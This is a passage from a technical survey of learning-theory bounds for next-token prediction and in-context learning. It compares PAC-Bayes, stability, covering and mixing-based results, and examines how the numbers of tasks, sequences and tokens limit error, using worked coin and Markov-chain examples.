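Yang and colleagues apply their method to a form of next-token prediction in which the model writes a chain of T′ tokens and only the last one counts as the answer. The training data show the entire chain, and some network in the class generates every chain exactly. Choosing any network that reproduces all the training chains brings the error rate down to ε with on the order of L D log((T+T′)D)/ε examples, up to a factor of log(1/ε) and a confidence term. In the worst case, no learning rule can reach this error rate with substantially fewer examples.

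This setting leaves out the randomness that the latent-process theorems are about. No network can reproduce coin tosses exactly, so the assumption fails on the coin example. The order of magnitude is still informative. Feder and Urbanke's coin model has two layers and 116,736 weights. For a hard-attention network of the same size reading 257 tosses, L D log(TD) is about 4 million, three times the number of training sequences. The trained softmax network was nearly perfect, so this measure of richness would greatly overstate how much data such a network needs.

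### PAC-Bayes bounds

Counting and covering treat all the predictors in a class alike. A PAC-Bayes bound instead depends on how far training moved the weights from where one expected them to be. The prior ν is a probability distribution over the weights, fixed without looking at the training data that the bound uses. The posterior μ is a distribution over the weights after training, for example because training is random or because someone adds noise to the final weights. (Both are distributions over weights, not over tasks.) With probability at least 1−δ, and again with losses that span a range of at most R,

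expected loss ≤ training loss + R √{[KL(μ‖ν) + log(2√n/δ)] / (2n)}

where both losses are averages over weights drawn from μ.

The proof uses the fact that, for any function g of the weights, the average of g under μ is at most KL(μ‖ν) plus the logarithm of the average of e^g under ν. It takes g to be a multiple of the squared gap between expected loss and training loss. This replaces the average under μ, a distribution that depends on the data, with an average under ν, a distribution that does not. Markov's inequality then completes the proof.

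KL(μ‖ν) reduces to the finite-class count, log|F|, when ν is uniform over |F| predictors and training picks one of them. A better prior can make the divergence much smaller. Suppose μ and ν are both Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.01 for each of a million weights. If the mean of every weight under μ is 0.01 from its mean under ν, the divergence is 500,000 nats, about a tenth of log|F| for a million 8-bit weights. At a distance of 0.003, it is 45,000 nats. The bound improves only if the network still has a low training loss when its weights are sampled from μ.

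One way to get a good prior is to learn it from part of the data. *Towards Auto-Regressive Next-Token Prediction*, by Gong and colleagues, does this in two stages. To cover new sequences on the training topics, it sets aside s′ of the s sequences per topic, trains one model on them to obtain the prior, and trains another on the rest to obtain the posterior. To cover new topics, it splits the topics in the same way. The sequences used for the prior no longer count in the denominator, which becomes K(s−s′)T for the first stage. In return, the divergence in that stage is at most G²C/s′, where G limits the size of the gradients and

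C = (β/2) e^(8βS) [1 − exp(−t/e^(8βS))]

Here t is the number of training steps, S limits the log ratio between the true and predicted probability of any token, and β is large when the training process has little noise.

Gong and colleagues give the model the topic as an input. Their bound goes to zero as K and s grow with the prompt length and the divergences fixed, so it cannot apply to a model that is given only the prompt unless one adds a prompt-length term. The bound also omits the training loss, and this omission makes sense only if some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution for every topic. As printed, the bound subtracts the optimisation error, so worse training would lower it.

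C can never exceed βt/2, however large the constant e^(8βS) is, because the factor in square brackets offsets it. With β = 1 and S = 3, which allows a token to receive a twentieth of its true probability, the constant is 26 billion, but C is at most 15,000 after 30,000 steps, the length of the paper's runs on real text. The bound then grows with training time and hardly depends on S.

This undermines the explanation for why larger models do better. Gong and colleagues argue that S is smaller for larger models, citing an empirical scaling law in which the loss falls as a power of the number of weights. But with 30,000 steps and β = 1, reducing S from 3 to 2 lowers C by only 0.2 per cent. S makes much difference only when it is near 1.3 or below, which means that the model never gives a token less than about a quarter of its true probability.

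The scaling law is also the wrong kind of evidence for S, because it describes an average loss, while S has to cover the worst token. To connect the two, the paper assumes that the true probability of the next token is close to 1, which is false for a coin flip and for much of language. And because the law summarises how trained models perform, a theorem that assumes it does not derive the benefit of size.

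### Stability

Stability arguments are based on how much the result changes if one piece of data changes. In the usual version, set out for example in *Generalization as a robust performance property of learning-enabled dynamical systems* (2026), that piece is one training example. A training method has uniform stability η if replacing any one example changes the trained model's loss on any input by at most η.

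The expected generalisation gap is then at most η. Exchanging one training sequence with a new sequence from the same distribution leaves all probabilities unchanged, but turns a sequence that the model trained on into one that it has never seen. The difference between expected and training loss is therefore the average effect of replacing one sequence, regardless of the size of the class.

Li, Ildiz and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Algorithms*, apply the idea to the prompt instead. They treat the trained transformer as a learning algorithm whose data are the prompt's examples, and assume that replacing one of k examples changes the transformer's expected loss by at most Q/k (they write K for Q). The coin predictor (h+1)/(k+2) is stable in this sense.

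The purpose of the assumption is to deal with dependence within a sequence. Each example affects its own prediction and all later ones. Suppose someone reveals a training sequence one example at a time and updates the expected average loss after each. Under the assumption, an example can change the total loss by at most about 1 + Q log T, and hence the average by that amount divided by T. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, a version of Hoeffding's for such step-by-step revelations, then shows that the average over n sequences strays by only about (1 + Q log T)/√(nT). Adding a cover of the class gives, with probability at least 1−2δ,

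excess risk ≤ 4Λε + 2(1 + Q log T) √{log(N(ε)/δ) / (c n T)}

for any ε, where losses lie between 0 and 1, Λ limits how fast the loss changes with the prediction, and c is a constant. A finite class is the case ε = 0. The reference predictor is the best member of the class, and the bound covers new sequences from the training tasks. New tasks require a further term.

Li and colleagues also prove that transformers can satisfy the assumption. If the matrices that produce the attention scores have size at most Γ/2 and the other matrices have size at most 1, then replacing one earlier example changes the output of an L-layer network by at most about

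((1+Γ)e^Γ)^L / k

The exponential dependence on depth seems to be a problem even at twelve layers. With Γ = 1, the bound drops below 1 at about 30 examples for two layers, but at 670 million examples for twelve. They argue that the dependence is tolerable because typical transformers are not very deep, with 12 to 48 layers in the variants of GPT-2 and BERT.

Making Γ small avoids the problem, but then attention can hardly distinguish between positions, since no position can get more than e^Γ times the weight of another. The counting construction for Markov chains needs attention to strongly favour matching tokens. With a match score of 5, Γ must be at least 5, and the stability constant for two layers is about 790,000. Li and colleagues show that stability can fail altogether if Γ grows like log k, which is roughly how fast the match score must grow for the construction to become exact.

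Trained networks behave better than the worst case. Li and colleagues trained 12-layer GPT-2-style models on several regression problems, then replaced one example in the prompt with a new one whose label was flipped. The resulting increase in error shrank as the prompt got longer, as the stability assumption requires. Training on noisy data made the models more stable.

If the prompt is the path of a dynamical system, changing the noise at one step changes every later state. The argument still works if the system retains only a fraction r of a disturbance at each step, but Q then grows in proportion to 1/(1−r). If r is 0.99, this factor is 100. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) covers a wider range of dependent sequences, as well as task distributions in which extreme tasks are fairly common. It also has to limit dependence over time, and its bound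 includes a constant for how strongly the model depends on older examples.

Shen, Wang and Xiang (2026), in *Towards Understanding In-Context Learning of Transformers Under Non-I.I.D. Scenarios*, obtain an error of order 1/√k under mild conditions, where k is the number of examples in the prompt. This rate depends on prompt length, so it does not bound the error caused by limited training data.

### Errors over long predictions

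In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of In-context Learning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) return to the stability of training. They bound it for transformers trained by mini-batch gradient descent, which computes each step from a small sample of the data, and relate it to the optimisation settings and the smoothness of the loss. Their error bound also shows that token-by-token mistakes accumulate over a long prediction and lead to what they call "generalisation collapse" if nothing limits the prediction's length.

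If the expected divergence is 0.01 nats per token, it adds up to 0.01m nats over a text of m tokens, by the chain rule for divergences. The total variation distance between real and generated texts is at most the square root of half this number. This bound reaches 1, the largest possible distance, at 200 tokens, so it no longer restricts how different the texts can be. A small error per token therefore doesn't rule out long outputs that look quite unlike the training data.

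Length alone does not cause the problem. A program that generates coin tosses by repeatedly sampling from (h+1)/(k+2) produces sequences with exactly the same distribution as tosses of coins with uniformly distributed biases, however long the sequences are. Yang and colleagues' theorem also covers long outputs, and the number of training examples it requires grows only with the logarithm of the chain's length. The proof treats each chain as either entirely right or wrong and bounds the share of wrong chains directly instead of adding up errors over tokens. This requires the chains to be deterministic.

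### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs | What it makes visible | Usual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite class | weights with a fixed number of bits | cost of each weight and each bit | 1/n under the Bernstein condition, otherwise 1/√n |
| Covering numbers | limits on the weights | effect of depth, width and weight size | same as for a finite class |
| VC dimension | yes–no answers and, for the log T result, hard attention | effect of input length when weights have no limit | 1/n, up to logarithms, if some member makes no errors, otherwise 1/√n |
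| PAC-Bayes | a prior chosen without the data in the bound, and low loss under noisy weights | how far training moved the weights | usually 1/√n |
| Stability to prompt examples | limited influence of each example, plus a cover | how dependence within a sequence affects the bound | 1/√(nT) on the training tasks |
| Stability of training | limited influence of each training sequence | effect of the optimisation settings | depends on how η falls with n |

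## Counting the training sample: tasks, sequences and tokens

A training set of 10,000 sequences with 100 tokens each contains a million tokens but at most 10,000 independent sequences. The complexity term in the bound is much smaller if it can be divided by the number of tokens instead of the number of sequences. Whether dividing by tokens is valid depends on what the model still has to learn. Every token carries information about what all tasks have in common, but each task is only one draw from the task distribution, however many tokens it produces.

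For coins we can calculate both effects exactly. Suppose that a model's prediction before the first toss is the overall frequency of heads in its training data. With n coins of uniformly distributed bias and T tosses of each, the expected squared difference between this frequency and the correct prediction, 1/2, is

1/(12n) + 1/(6nT)

The first term comes from the choice of coins and the second from the tosses. With a million tosses in total, the error is 0.0000085 for 10,000 coins tossed 100 times each, and 0.00083 for 100 coins tossed 10,000 times each. The error is about a hundred times larger for the second data set, although both have the same number of tokens.

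### Dependence within a sequence

The T losses from one sequence are not independent measurements of a model's expected loss. Tokens generated from the same latent variable can be correlated however far apart they are. For example, if a coin's bias is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, any two of its tosses have a correlation of 1/3. Words in a text also depend on the words just before them, and neighbouring predictions use overlapping contexts.

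Martingale arguments avoid this problem by subtracting from the model's loss on each token t its expected value given all the earlier tokens. The difference, Z_t, has mean zero whatever the earlier tokens were. For a later token u, the product Z_t Z_u also has mean zero, because Z_t is already known when token u arrives. The variances therefore add up as they would for independent losses. If losses span a range of at most R, the average of Z_t over n sequences of T tokens has a standard deviation of at most R/(2√(nT)). For R = 12 nats and a million tokens, this bound is 0.006 nats. The calculation applies to one fixed predictor, so a proof still has to combine it with a measure of how rich the class of predictors is.

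The argument needs no assumption about how tokens depend on each other, but it bounds the expected loss only on prefixes that occurred in training. Suppose the training data are one long sequence of tosses from a coin with bias 0.9. A model that always predicts 0.9 does very well on almost all of that sequence's prefixes, because the Bayes prediction on them is also close to 0.9. On new coins, its loss is 1.02 bits per toss higher than that of a predictor that is given each coin's bias, compared with only 0.28 bits higher for a model that always predicts 1/2.

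*On the Sample Complexity of Next-Token Prediction* (Yüksel and Flammarion, 2025) bounds both the in-sample and out-of-sample error of the empirical risk minimiser on Markov chains of order r. It assumes that the model's logits, the scores it converts into probabilities, are bounded and cannot change abruptly with the input. The in-sample error, measured on the training contexts, falls at the optimal rate in the number of tokens. The out-of-sample error has an additional term that depends on how quickly the chain mixes. Both rates depend on the richness of the model class, so the error need not grow exponentially with r, unlike the error of a table that counts what followed each context.

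### What mixing adds

If a chain soon forgets where it started, one long sequence visits contexts in roughly the proportions in which new sequences will contain them. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data*, by Kavian and colleagues, puts a price on slower forgetting. The expected generalisation gap is at most

[2B(1+2r) + log W] · √(τI / (2nT))

where r is the context length, the logits lie between −B and B, and I is the information that the trained weights contain about the training data. The number τ comes from the mixing time. It is 4 for independent tokens and about 307 for the two-state chain that switches with probability 0.01. In this bound, 1,000 tokens from that chain are worth about 13 independent ones.

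The factor 1+2r accounts for overlapping contexts, since changing one token can affect its own loss and the next r losses. With B = 10, r = 1,000 and W = 30,000, the expression in square brackets is about 40,000, which makes the bound very loose. Kavian and colleagues improve it by treating the last r tokens as the chain's state. This reduces the bracketed expression to about 30, but the mixing time is then at least r, because it takes r steps to replace every token in the state. For independent tokens, the resulting bound is about 42 times lower.

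A longer context is worth this drawback only if it improves prediction. On ETTh2, a time series of hourly measurements, Kavian and colleagues found no statistically supported improvement from using more than about 24 hours of history.

Predicting how a sequence will continue does not require mixing. *Optimal prediction of Markov chains with and without spectral gap* (2021) considers predicting the next state from one observed sequence of length T. With W ≥ 3 states, the best achievable worst-case divergence is of order (W²/T) log(T/W²), with no condition on the mixing time. The abstract of Wharton's talk *Next-Symbol Prediction Without Mixing* gives the intuition that a chain moving at a "glacial speed" is easy to predict, even though its transition probabilities are impossible to estimate.

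For example, a two-state chain that switches with probability 0.001 at each step has a 37 per cent chance of never leaving its initial state in 1,000 steps. Predicting no change would almost always be right for the next step, but a sequence that never switched would contain no data about the other state, where half of all new sequences start.

A test prompt is a new sequence, so slow mixing matters for in-context learning. The hidden task is the extreme case of slow mixing, because it never changes within a sequence. Even a training sequence long enough to visit every state of a Markov chain contains only one task.

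### Dividing a fixed budget

The bound of Wakayama and Suzuki on the Bayes gap counts both examples and tasks. Each training sequence has a new task, so n = K. With m features, examples of dimension d and a Bayes predictor of smoothness α, the order of the bound is, without logarithms,

m^(−2α/d) + m/(nT) + 1/n

The proof uses standard learning theory across the n sequences, which are independent. Within each sequence, it uses sequential learning theory, which extends martingale arguments to whole classes of predictors.

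Making the first two terms equal gives m = (nT)^(d/(d+2α)), and the bound becomes

(nT)^(−2α/(d+2α)) + 1/n

For d = 2 and α = 1, this is 1/√(nT) + 1/n, with m = √(nT). A million examples then give the following values, leaving out constants:

| Tasks n | Examples per task T | 1/√(nT) | 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

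With 100 tasks, doubling the length of every sequence lowers the sum of the two terms only from 0.0110 to 0.0107, but doubling the number of tasks lowers it to 0.0057. With 10,000 tasks, the two changes have almost the same effect, because the first term dominates and depends only on the total number of examples.

In general, the number of tasks is the limiting factor when n is below T^(2α/d), but this threshold can be misleadingly low. With d = 10 and α = 1, a million examples reduce the first term only to 0.1, and ten tasks are enough to reduce 1/n to the same value. Ten tasks would not be a good training set. The threshold is this low because the bound on the first term is too weak for the number of tasks to matter.

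Longer sequences cannot replace more tasks because they give better estimates of the tasks already drawn, not of the distribution those tasks came from. How much this matters depends on the length of the test prompt. Suppose a model predicts heads with probability (h+2a)/(k+2), where a is the frequency of heads in training. If the training sequences are very long, its Bayes gap after k tosses is

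1 / [3n(k+2)²]

This is 1/(12n) before the first toss and 36 times smaller after ten, when the tosses in the prompt have largely corrected for the error in the prior. Wakayama and Suzuki average the Bayes gap over all prompt lengths up to T. For this model, that average is about 0.2/(nT), so their 1/n term is far too loose here. The gap is of order 1/n for the first few predictions, but averaging over long sequences can hide this.

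### Opposite predictions about sequence length

Two other theorems appear to disagree about whether longer training sequences help at all. In *Towards Auto-Regressive Next-Token Prediction*, Gong and colleagues bound the error on new sequences from the training topics at a rate of 1/√(KsT), which falls as T grows. For new topics, they add a term of order 1/√(Kk), where k is the length of the test prompt. (Both rates leave out the PAC-Bayes divergences.)

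By contrast, in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, Azizian and Hasan bound the generalisation gap for new tasks, with one training sequence per task, by a quantity of order

L√T · (1 + A√T + BT) / √K

Three constants, all of which can depend on T, describe the model and the data:

- L limits how much changing one token can change the model's predictions, averaged over the sequence.
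- A limits how much changing the task can change the distribution of a token.
- B limits how much changing one token can change the distribution of later ones.

If A stays constant as T grows, the dependence on length is as follows:

| L | B | Order of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| falls as 1/T | zero | 1/√K |
| falls as 1/T | constant | √(T/K) |
| constant | zero | T/√K |
| constant | constant | T^(3/2)/√K |

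In the last case, doubling T requires K to grow eightfold to keep the bound the same. Azizian and Hasan note that L is typically bounded for transformers whose context covers the whole sequence, and that it can fall as 1/T if the context has a fixed, shorter length. L can also be small when the context is long. The coin rule (h+1)/(k+2) uses every toss, but it is stable enough to keep L at about (log T)/T. Tosses are independent given the bias, so B is zero and the bound is of order (log T)/√K, which hardly depends on sequence length.

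Part of the disagreement arises because some results bound the generalisation gap and others bound the excess risk. Some coins are easier to predict than others. If the biases are uniformly distributed, the entropy of a toss has a standard deviation of 0.27 bits across coins. The training loss on 100 coins therefore typically differs from its expected value by about 0.027 bits, however long the sequences are. Even the exact Bayes predictor has a generalisation gap of this size, although its excess risk is zero. So a bound on the gap for new tasks cannot generally fall faster than 1/√K, while Wakayama and Suzuki's bound on the excess risk can contain a 1/n term.

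The papers also treat dependence differently. Azizian and Hasan follow the effect of changing one token through all later tokens and predictions, while Gong and colleagues do not limit a token's influence on later ones. Their rate is plausible for prefixes in the training data, but it needs another condition to hold for new sequences. Suppose every sequence on a topic repeats a single symbol, either A or B with equal chance, and the training set is one long sequence of As. Among predictors that ignore the prompt, the empirical risk minimiser gives A the highest probability it can. That prediction is badly wrong on half of all new sequences, regardless of T. Training on many independent sequences would solve the problem, as would mixing.

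The 1/√(Kk) term has a similar problem with tasks. If the only training coin has bias 0.9, a model that can choose among 99 constant predictions, from 0.01 to 0.99, will choose 0.9. The PAC-Bayes divergence is at most log 99, or 4.6 nats, so both terms go to zero as s and k grow, but the model's average excess loss on new coins stays at 1.02 bits per toss. All the losses within one test prompt share a task, so a longer prompt does not average over tasks. Gong and colleagues describe their bound as tighter than the earlier one by Li and colleagues, whose corresponding term is 1/√K, but this example suggests that the older rate is safer.

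Their experiments on GINC used 10, 20 or 30 topics, 20 to 100 sequences per topic, and sequences of 1,280 to 10,240 tokens. Performance improved with each of these numbers and with prompt length. These trends agree with the theorem, but increasing K at a fixed s also increases n, so they don't show whether a new topic helps more than another sequence on an existing topic.

Azizian and Hasan tested the effect of dependence more directly, using stochastic Volterra equations, which describe random processes whose whole past influences the present, with a weight that falls as a power of the elapsed time. A smaller power, or kernel exponent, means a longer memory. In each task, a different neural network governed the process, and the context length was 32. Cutting the number of training tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the squared prediction error for a kernel exponent of 1.0 but barely changed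 it for 2.0.

This supports the prediction that strongly dependent data need more tasks. A bound proportional to 1/√K also rises by a factor of 3.2 when K falls tenfold. The match may be partly accidental, because the theorem bounds the generalisation gap while the experiment measured total error. Because the context length was fixed, the experiment doesn't show whether the gap grows with T.

The theorem allows for extreme tasks, which weakens its guarantee. The bound grows logarithmically in 1/δ only if δ is at least K·e^(−j), where K is the number of tasks and j is the number of finite moments of the task distribution. With 1,000 tasks and δ = 0.05, this requires at least ten finite moments. For smaller δ, the bound grows as δ^(−1/j). With only two finite moments, reducing the failure probability δ by a factor of 100 multiplies the bound by ten.

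### Repeated tasks and the dimension of the task family

Many data sets contain several sequences from the same task. If each of K coins supplies s sequences of T tosses, the error in the opening prediction becomes

1/(12K) + 1/(6KsT)

Drawing more sequences from the same coin reduces only the second term. So when tasks repeat, it is safer to replace 1/n with 1/K in bounds that assume a new task for every sequence. For coins, doubling s has the same effect as doubling T. For a slowly mixing Markov chain, more sequences are better than longer ones, because each new sequence restarts the chain. Azizian and Hasan extend their theorem to repeated tasks and report a better dependence on the amount of data.

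Repetition also makes it easier for a flexible model to memorise the training tasks. The model may then approach the Bayes predictor for those K tasks instead of for the full task distribution. With 100 memorised coins, a new coin's bias typically lies within about 0.007 of the nearest memorised one. The resulting squared error, roughly 1/(2K²) or 0.00005, does not disappear as the prompt gets longer. It exceeds the ordinary posterior variance after about 3,300 tosses, so memorisation does little harm on short prompts.

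Memorisation does more harm when tasks vary in more ways. In a family of dimension d_t, the squared distance from a new task to the nearest of K training tasks is of order K^(−2/d_t). Halving it takes about 1.4 times as many tasks in one dimension, but 32 times as many in ten.

Shi, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners*, turn this idea into a bound for regression. They define d_t by the number of representative functions needed to cover the family: covering it to within a distance ε takes about ε^(−d_t) functions. Their transformer stores these functions, compares them with the examples in the prompt, and averages their values at the new input, giving most weight to the closest matches. With K training prompts, each from a new task and with k examples, the expected squared error is of order

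k^(−1/3) + (k²/K)^(2/(d_t + 3d_x/α + 2))

without logarithms, where d_x is the dimension of the inputs and α, at most 1, is the smoothness of the functions.

Prompt length has opposite effects on the two terms. More examples identify the task better, but the number of weights in the construction grows as k², and a larger network needs more training tasks. Longer prompts also don't provide more training targets, because training scores only one prediction per prompt, whereas Wakayama and Suzuki score a prediction at every position. Shi and colleagues make a comparison with four other regression bounds, and in three of them the training term also grows with prompt length.

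To show the effect of dimension, Shi and colleagues trained transformers on quadratic functions of five variables. One model saw the full family, which has 21 coefficients. The other saw only a two-dimensional subspace, without being told which one. Both took the same test, on functions from that subspace. Ridge regression had to estimate all 21 coefficients from each prompt:

| Examples k | Trained on full family | Trained on subspace | Ridge regression |
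|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.078 | 0.677 |
| 8 | 0.500 | 0.031 | 0.478 |
| 16 | 0.355 | 0.017 | 0.165 |
| 20 | 0.267 | 0.016 | 0.038 |

The values are mean squared errors. Ridge regression needed 20 examples, the longest prompt in the test, to get a lower error than the subspace model had with four. The subspace model had evidently learned during training much of the structure that ridge regression had to estimate from the prompt.

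Neither transformer was close to optimal. If labels are noise-free, as in the theory, two examples generally determine two coefficients, so almost all of the subspace model's remaining error is a Bayes gap. At 20 examples, the full-family model had seven times the error of ridge regression, which suggests the same amount of training was much less adequate for the larger family.

The bound follows the same trend but overstates how many tasks are needed. With d_x = 5 and α = 1, halving the training term takes about 700 times as many tasks when d_t = 2, and more than 500,000 times as many when d_t = 21.

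Wakayama and Suzuki's bound has no term for the task dimension, even though their tasks can come from several complicated families. Their theorem limits the number of weights in the encoder, but only the size of the weight matrices in the decoder. The decoder has to store whatever distinguishes one task distribution from another. Leaving out the task dimension therefore depends on a fairly simple decoder being good enough, which is worth checking for each family.

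### Training length and test length

A model trained on sequences of a thousand examples may receive only five at test time. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, give the two lengths separate terms. With K tasks, T training examples per task and k ≤ T examples in the test prompt, the excess risk over the best predictor in the class for prompts of length k is of order

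K^(−1/d_t) + T^(−1/d) + k^(−1/d) + 1/T

Here d is the combined dimension of an input and its label, and d_t measures how complex the task distribution is. The same rate holds for models that predict each label from the preceding examples and for masked models, which predict each label from all the other examples.

The proof assumes that a small change in the set of examples changes the prediction only slightly. Errors then depend on how closely the K tasks represent the task distribution, and how closely T or k examples represent one task. The term k^(−1/d) allows for the possibility that a predictor chosen for long contexts does badly on short ones. This may be too cautious for ordinary next-token training, which includes prompts of every length up to T. The term is distinct from the prompt-length term P(k), because the reference predictor also sees only k examples.

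For a fixed total of KT examples, the best division makes the first two terms equal, so K should be about T^(d_t/d). With a million examples, d = 3 and d_t = 6, this gives 10,000 tasks with 100 examples each. Both terms are then 0.22, ignoring constants, and halving them would take 512 times as much data. The rates are this slow because they have to hold for every predictor that satisfies the smoothness assumption. For a simple family, such as coins, the same division of the data could give a much smaller error.

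### Finding the count that limits a bound

If T grows while K stays fixed, whatever remains of the bound can be reduced only with more tasks, longer test prompts or a better model class. The table leaves out constants, logarithms and PAC-Bayes divergences.

| Bound | What is new at test time | As T grows with K fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Wakayama and Suzuki, m tuned | tasks | falls towards 1/K |
| Gong and colleagues, training topics | sequences only | falls to zero |
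| Gong and colleagues, new topics | tasks | falls towards 1/√(Kk) |
| Azizian and Hasan | tasks | can level off or grow, depending on L, A and B |
| Shi and colleagues, T = k | tasks | training term grows |
| Liu and colleagues | tasks | falls towards K^(−1/d_t) + k^(−1/d) |

The following procedure applies the check to a particular theorem and data set:

1. Count the distinct tasks. Some bounds do not mention them. For example, Li et al. (2025), in *On the Generalization Ability of Next-Token-Prediction Pretraining*, relate generalisation to the number of sequences, their maximum length and the number of parameters. If such a bound assumes independent sequences, sequences that share a task do not all count as separate draws.
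2. Check whether the result covers new tasks or only new sequences from the training tasks, and whether it bounds an excess risk or a generalisation gap.
3. Look for length in the constants. A mixing time, a limit on the model's sensitivity or the size of the network may grow with T and cancel the benefit of having more tokens.
4. Let T go to infinity with K fixed. If a bound for new tasks goes to zero, try it with K = 1. Unless one task reveals all the others, the theorem must have a hidden condition or a mistake.
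5. Let K go to infinity with T and k fixed. No number of additional tasks will remove what is left.
6. Put in the actual numbers, then double K, s and T in turn, adjusting the size of the model each time if the theorem allows it. The count whose doubling lowers the bound most is the limiting one.
7. If the total budget is fixed, double K and halve T instead. With 100 tasks of 10,000 examples, this lowers Wakayama and Suzuki's bound from 0.011 to 0.006 in the example with d = 2. With 10,000 tasks of 100 examples, it lowers the bound only from 0.00110 to 0.00105, so collecting new tasks is worthwhile only if they cost little more than longer sequences.

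## Assembling a full bound for a language model with a hidden context

A full bound must account for a short prompt, an imperfect transformer and a finite training set at the same time. Kong and colleagues prove one for a model of text in which every document has its own hidden context. Each term in their bound comes from an identifiable part of the text model or the network, so we can ask whether the number of documents, the number of tokens per document or the size of the network limits the error.

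### A shared language and a private context

The model gives every word in the vocabulary a score and turns the scores into probabilities. Each score has two parts:

probability that w comes next ∝ exp[ g(last r1 words) · φ1(w) + h(last r2 words) · φ2(w) ]

The sign ∝ means we still have to divide by the sum over the vocabulary, and each dot is an inner product of two vectors. The linguistic function g is the same in all documents. It makes "nice" or "bad" likely after "the weather was", and "cat" unlikely. The generator draws a new context function h for each document, so h is the task, and n = K.

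Adding scores multiplies probabilities. Suppose g gives "beer" and "menu" the same score after "ordered a". If the context score is 1 for "beer" and −1 for "menu", as it might be in a story about a bar, then "beer" is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as "menu".

φ1 and φ2 are embeddings, which represent words as vectors so that similar words lie close together. The linguistic embedding φ1(w) is a point in a cube with m1 dimensions, and the context embedding φ2(w) is a point on the unit sphere in m2 dimensions. Two embeddings are useful because "beer" and "menu" fit many of the same sentences but belong to different scenes. The functions g and h receive the embeddings of the preceding words and return vectors of dimension m1 and m2. The coordinates of g lie between −δ1 and δ1, while h always has length δ2.

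The embeddings also make it possible to assume that g and h are smooth, meaning that their outputs change little when their inputs move a little. This is reasonable because similar phrases, such as "I am very glad to" and "I feel really happy to", should have similar continuations. For β at most 1, smoothness β means that moving the input by ε changes the output by at most a constant times ε^β. Larger values of β restrict the derivatives as well. The theorem allows any smoothness β1 for g, but the smoothness β2 of h is at most 1.

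For a fixed vocabulary, this smoothness assumption rules nothing out, since some smooth function passes through any finite set of values. It is a real restriction only if the constant stays the same as the vocabulary size W grows. In that case, the bound has a much better dependence on W. Without structure, the error of an order-one chain cannot fall faster than about W/T, which is 5 for 50,000 words and 10,000 tokens. For a small, fixed vocabulary, simple counting remains the best method.

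### One scored prediction per document

Each training document has T+1 tokens. The transformer reads the first T and predicts the last, and the training loss counts only that prediction, whereas real language models train on their predictions at every position. With 100 million documents of 10,000 tokens each, the theorem's training procedure processes a trillion tokens but computes the loss on only 100 million predictions.

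Test prompts also have T tokens, so k = T. A term that falls with T therefore describes the effect of prompt length. The loss is cross-entropy, and the reference predictor is given h.

### How attention estimates the context

The transformer does not receive h, so it has to estimate h(z) from what followed similar words earlier in the document. Here z stands for the context embeddings of the last r2 words. Shared language rules make this estimate harder, because a word may have appeared often only because g makes it likely.

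Suppose a vocabulary has four words whose context embeddings point north, east, south and west, and h points east with length 1. If all linguistic scores are zero, the east word has probability 0.53, the west word 0.07, and the other two 0.20 each, so the average embedding of the next word points east.

Now suppose g makes the north word ten times likelier relative to the others. Its probability rises to 0.71, and the average embedding points mostly north. Dividing each word's embedding by the factor g contributed (10 for the north word, 1 for the rest) corrects this. The average points due east again, although its length has dropped from 0.46 to 0.17.

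Kong and colleagues use the same correction in general. For each position they define

Y = φ2(w) / exp[ g(preceding words) · φ1(w) ]

where w is the word at that position. Given the preceding words, the expected value of Y is

Σ exp[h(z) · φ2(w)] φ2(w) / Σ exp[g · φ1(w) + h(z) · φ2(w)]

The numerator no longer depends on the linguistic function. If the context embeddings cover the sphere evenly, the numerator points in the direction of h(z) by symmetry. The denominator is positive, so it affects only the length. That length can change abruptly between similar contexts, because words with similar context embeddings may have very different linguistic embeddings. Since only the direction is reliable, the model fixes the length of h at δ2 so that the network can find the direction and then set the length.

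To average Y over similar contexts, the construction uses a Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a standard method for estimating a function from noisy examples. Let z_s be the context embeddings of the r2 words before position s. The estimate at z is a weighted average of the Y_s, where the weight of position s is proportional to

exp[ −|z_s − z|² / (2λ²) ]

The bandwidth λ determines how similar an earlier context must be to count.

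Softmax attention can compute this average. Each φ2(w) has length 1, so z_s and z both have squared length r2, and −|z_s − z|²/(2λ²) equals (z_s · z − r2)/λ². The term r2/λ² is the same for all positions and cancels, so attention with scores z_s · z/λ² gives exactly the right weights. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) derives the same identity for vectors of length 1 and notes that the bandwidth is the square root of the softmax temperature, the number that divides the dot products.

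The transformer needs two blocks:

1. The encoder replaces each word with its two embeddings and adds a code for its position.
2. In the first attention layer, each head looks back a fixed number of positions and copies the embedding it finds there. With r1 + r2 heads, every position can collect the preceding words it needs.
3. The first feed-forward network approximates g, computes Y for each position, and divides the context embeddings by λ.
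4. The second attention layer computes the weighted average of the Y_s.
5. The second feed-forward network rescales that average to length δ2, and the decoder takes inner products with the word embeddings to get W scores.

To look back a fixed distance, attention has to tell neighbouring positions apart, which is hard if the position code is a single slow wave. In a document of 10,000 tokens, the inner product of neighbouring codes is then only 5 × 10⁻⁹ below that of identical codes, so softmax would need enormous weights to separate them. Kong and colleagues combine at least 2 log T waves of different speeds, which raises the gap to at least 0.12, so weights of order log²T are enough.

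The second attention layer also excludes the first and last log²T positions, about 85 at each end when T = 10,000. The early positions still depend on how the document began, and the late ones overlap with or strongly depend on the current context.

### The bandwidth trade-off

A wide kernel includes contexts that differ from the current one. If a context differs by about λ, its value of h differs by up to about λ^β2, which adds a squared error of order λ^(2β2). A narrow kernel reduces this bias but averages over fewer positions, so its estimate is noisier.

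To measure the noise, compute the share of the vocabulary within distance λ of each word, and let q(λ) be the smallest of these shares. A context of r2 words matches roughly a share q(λ)^r2 or more of other contexts in every position, so at least about T·q(λ)^r2 positions contribute, and the variance is of order 1/(T·q(λ)^r2). If the embeddings cover the sphere evenly, q(λ) is of order λ^(m2−1).

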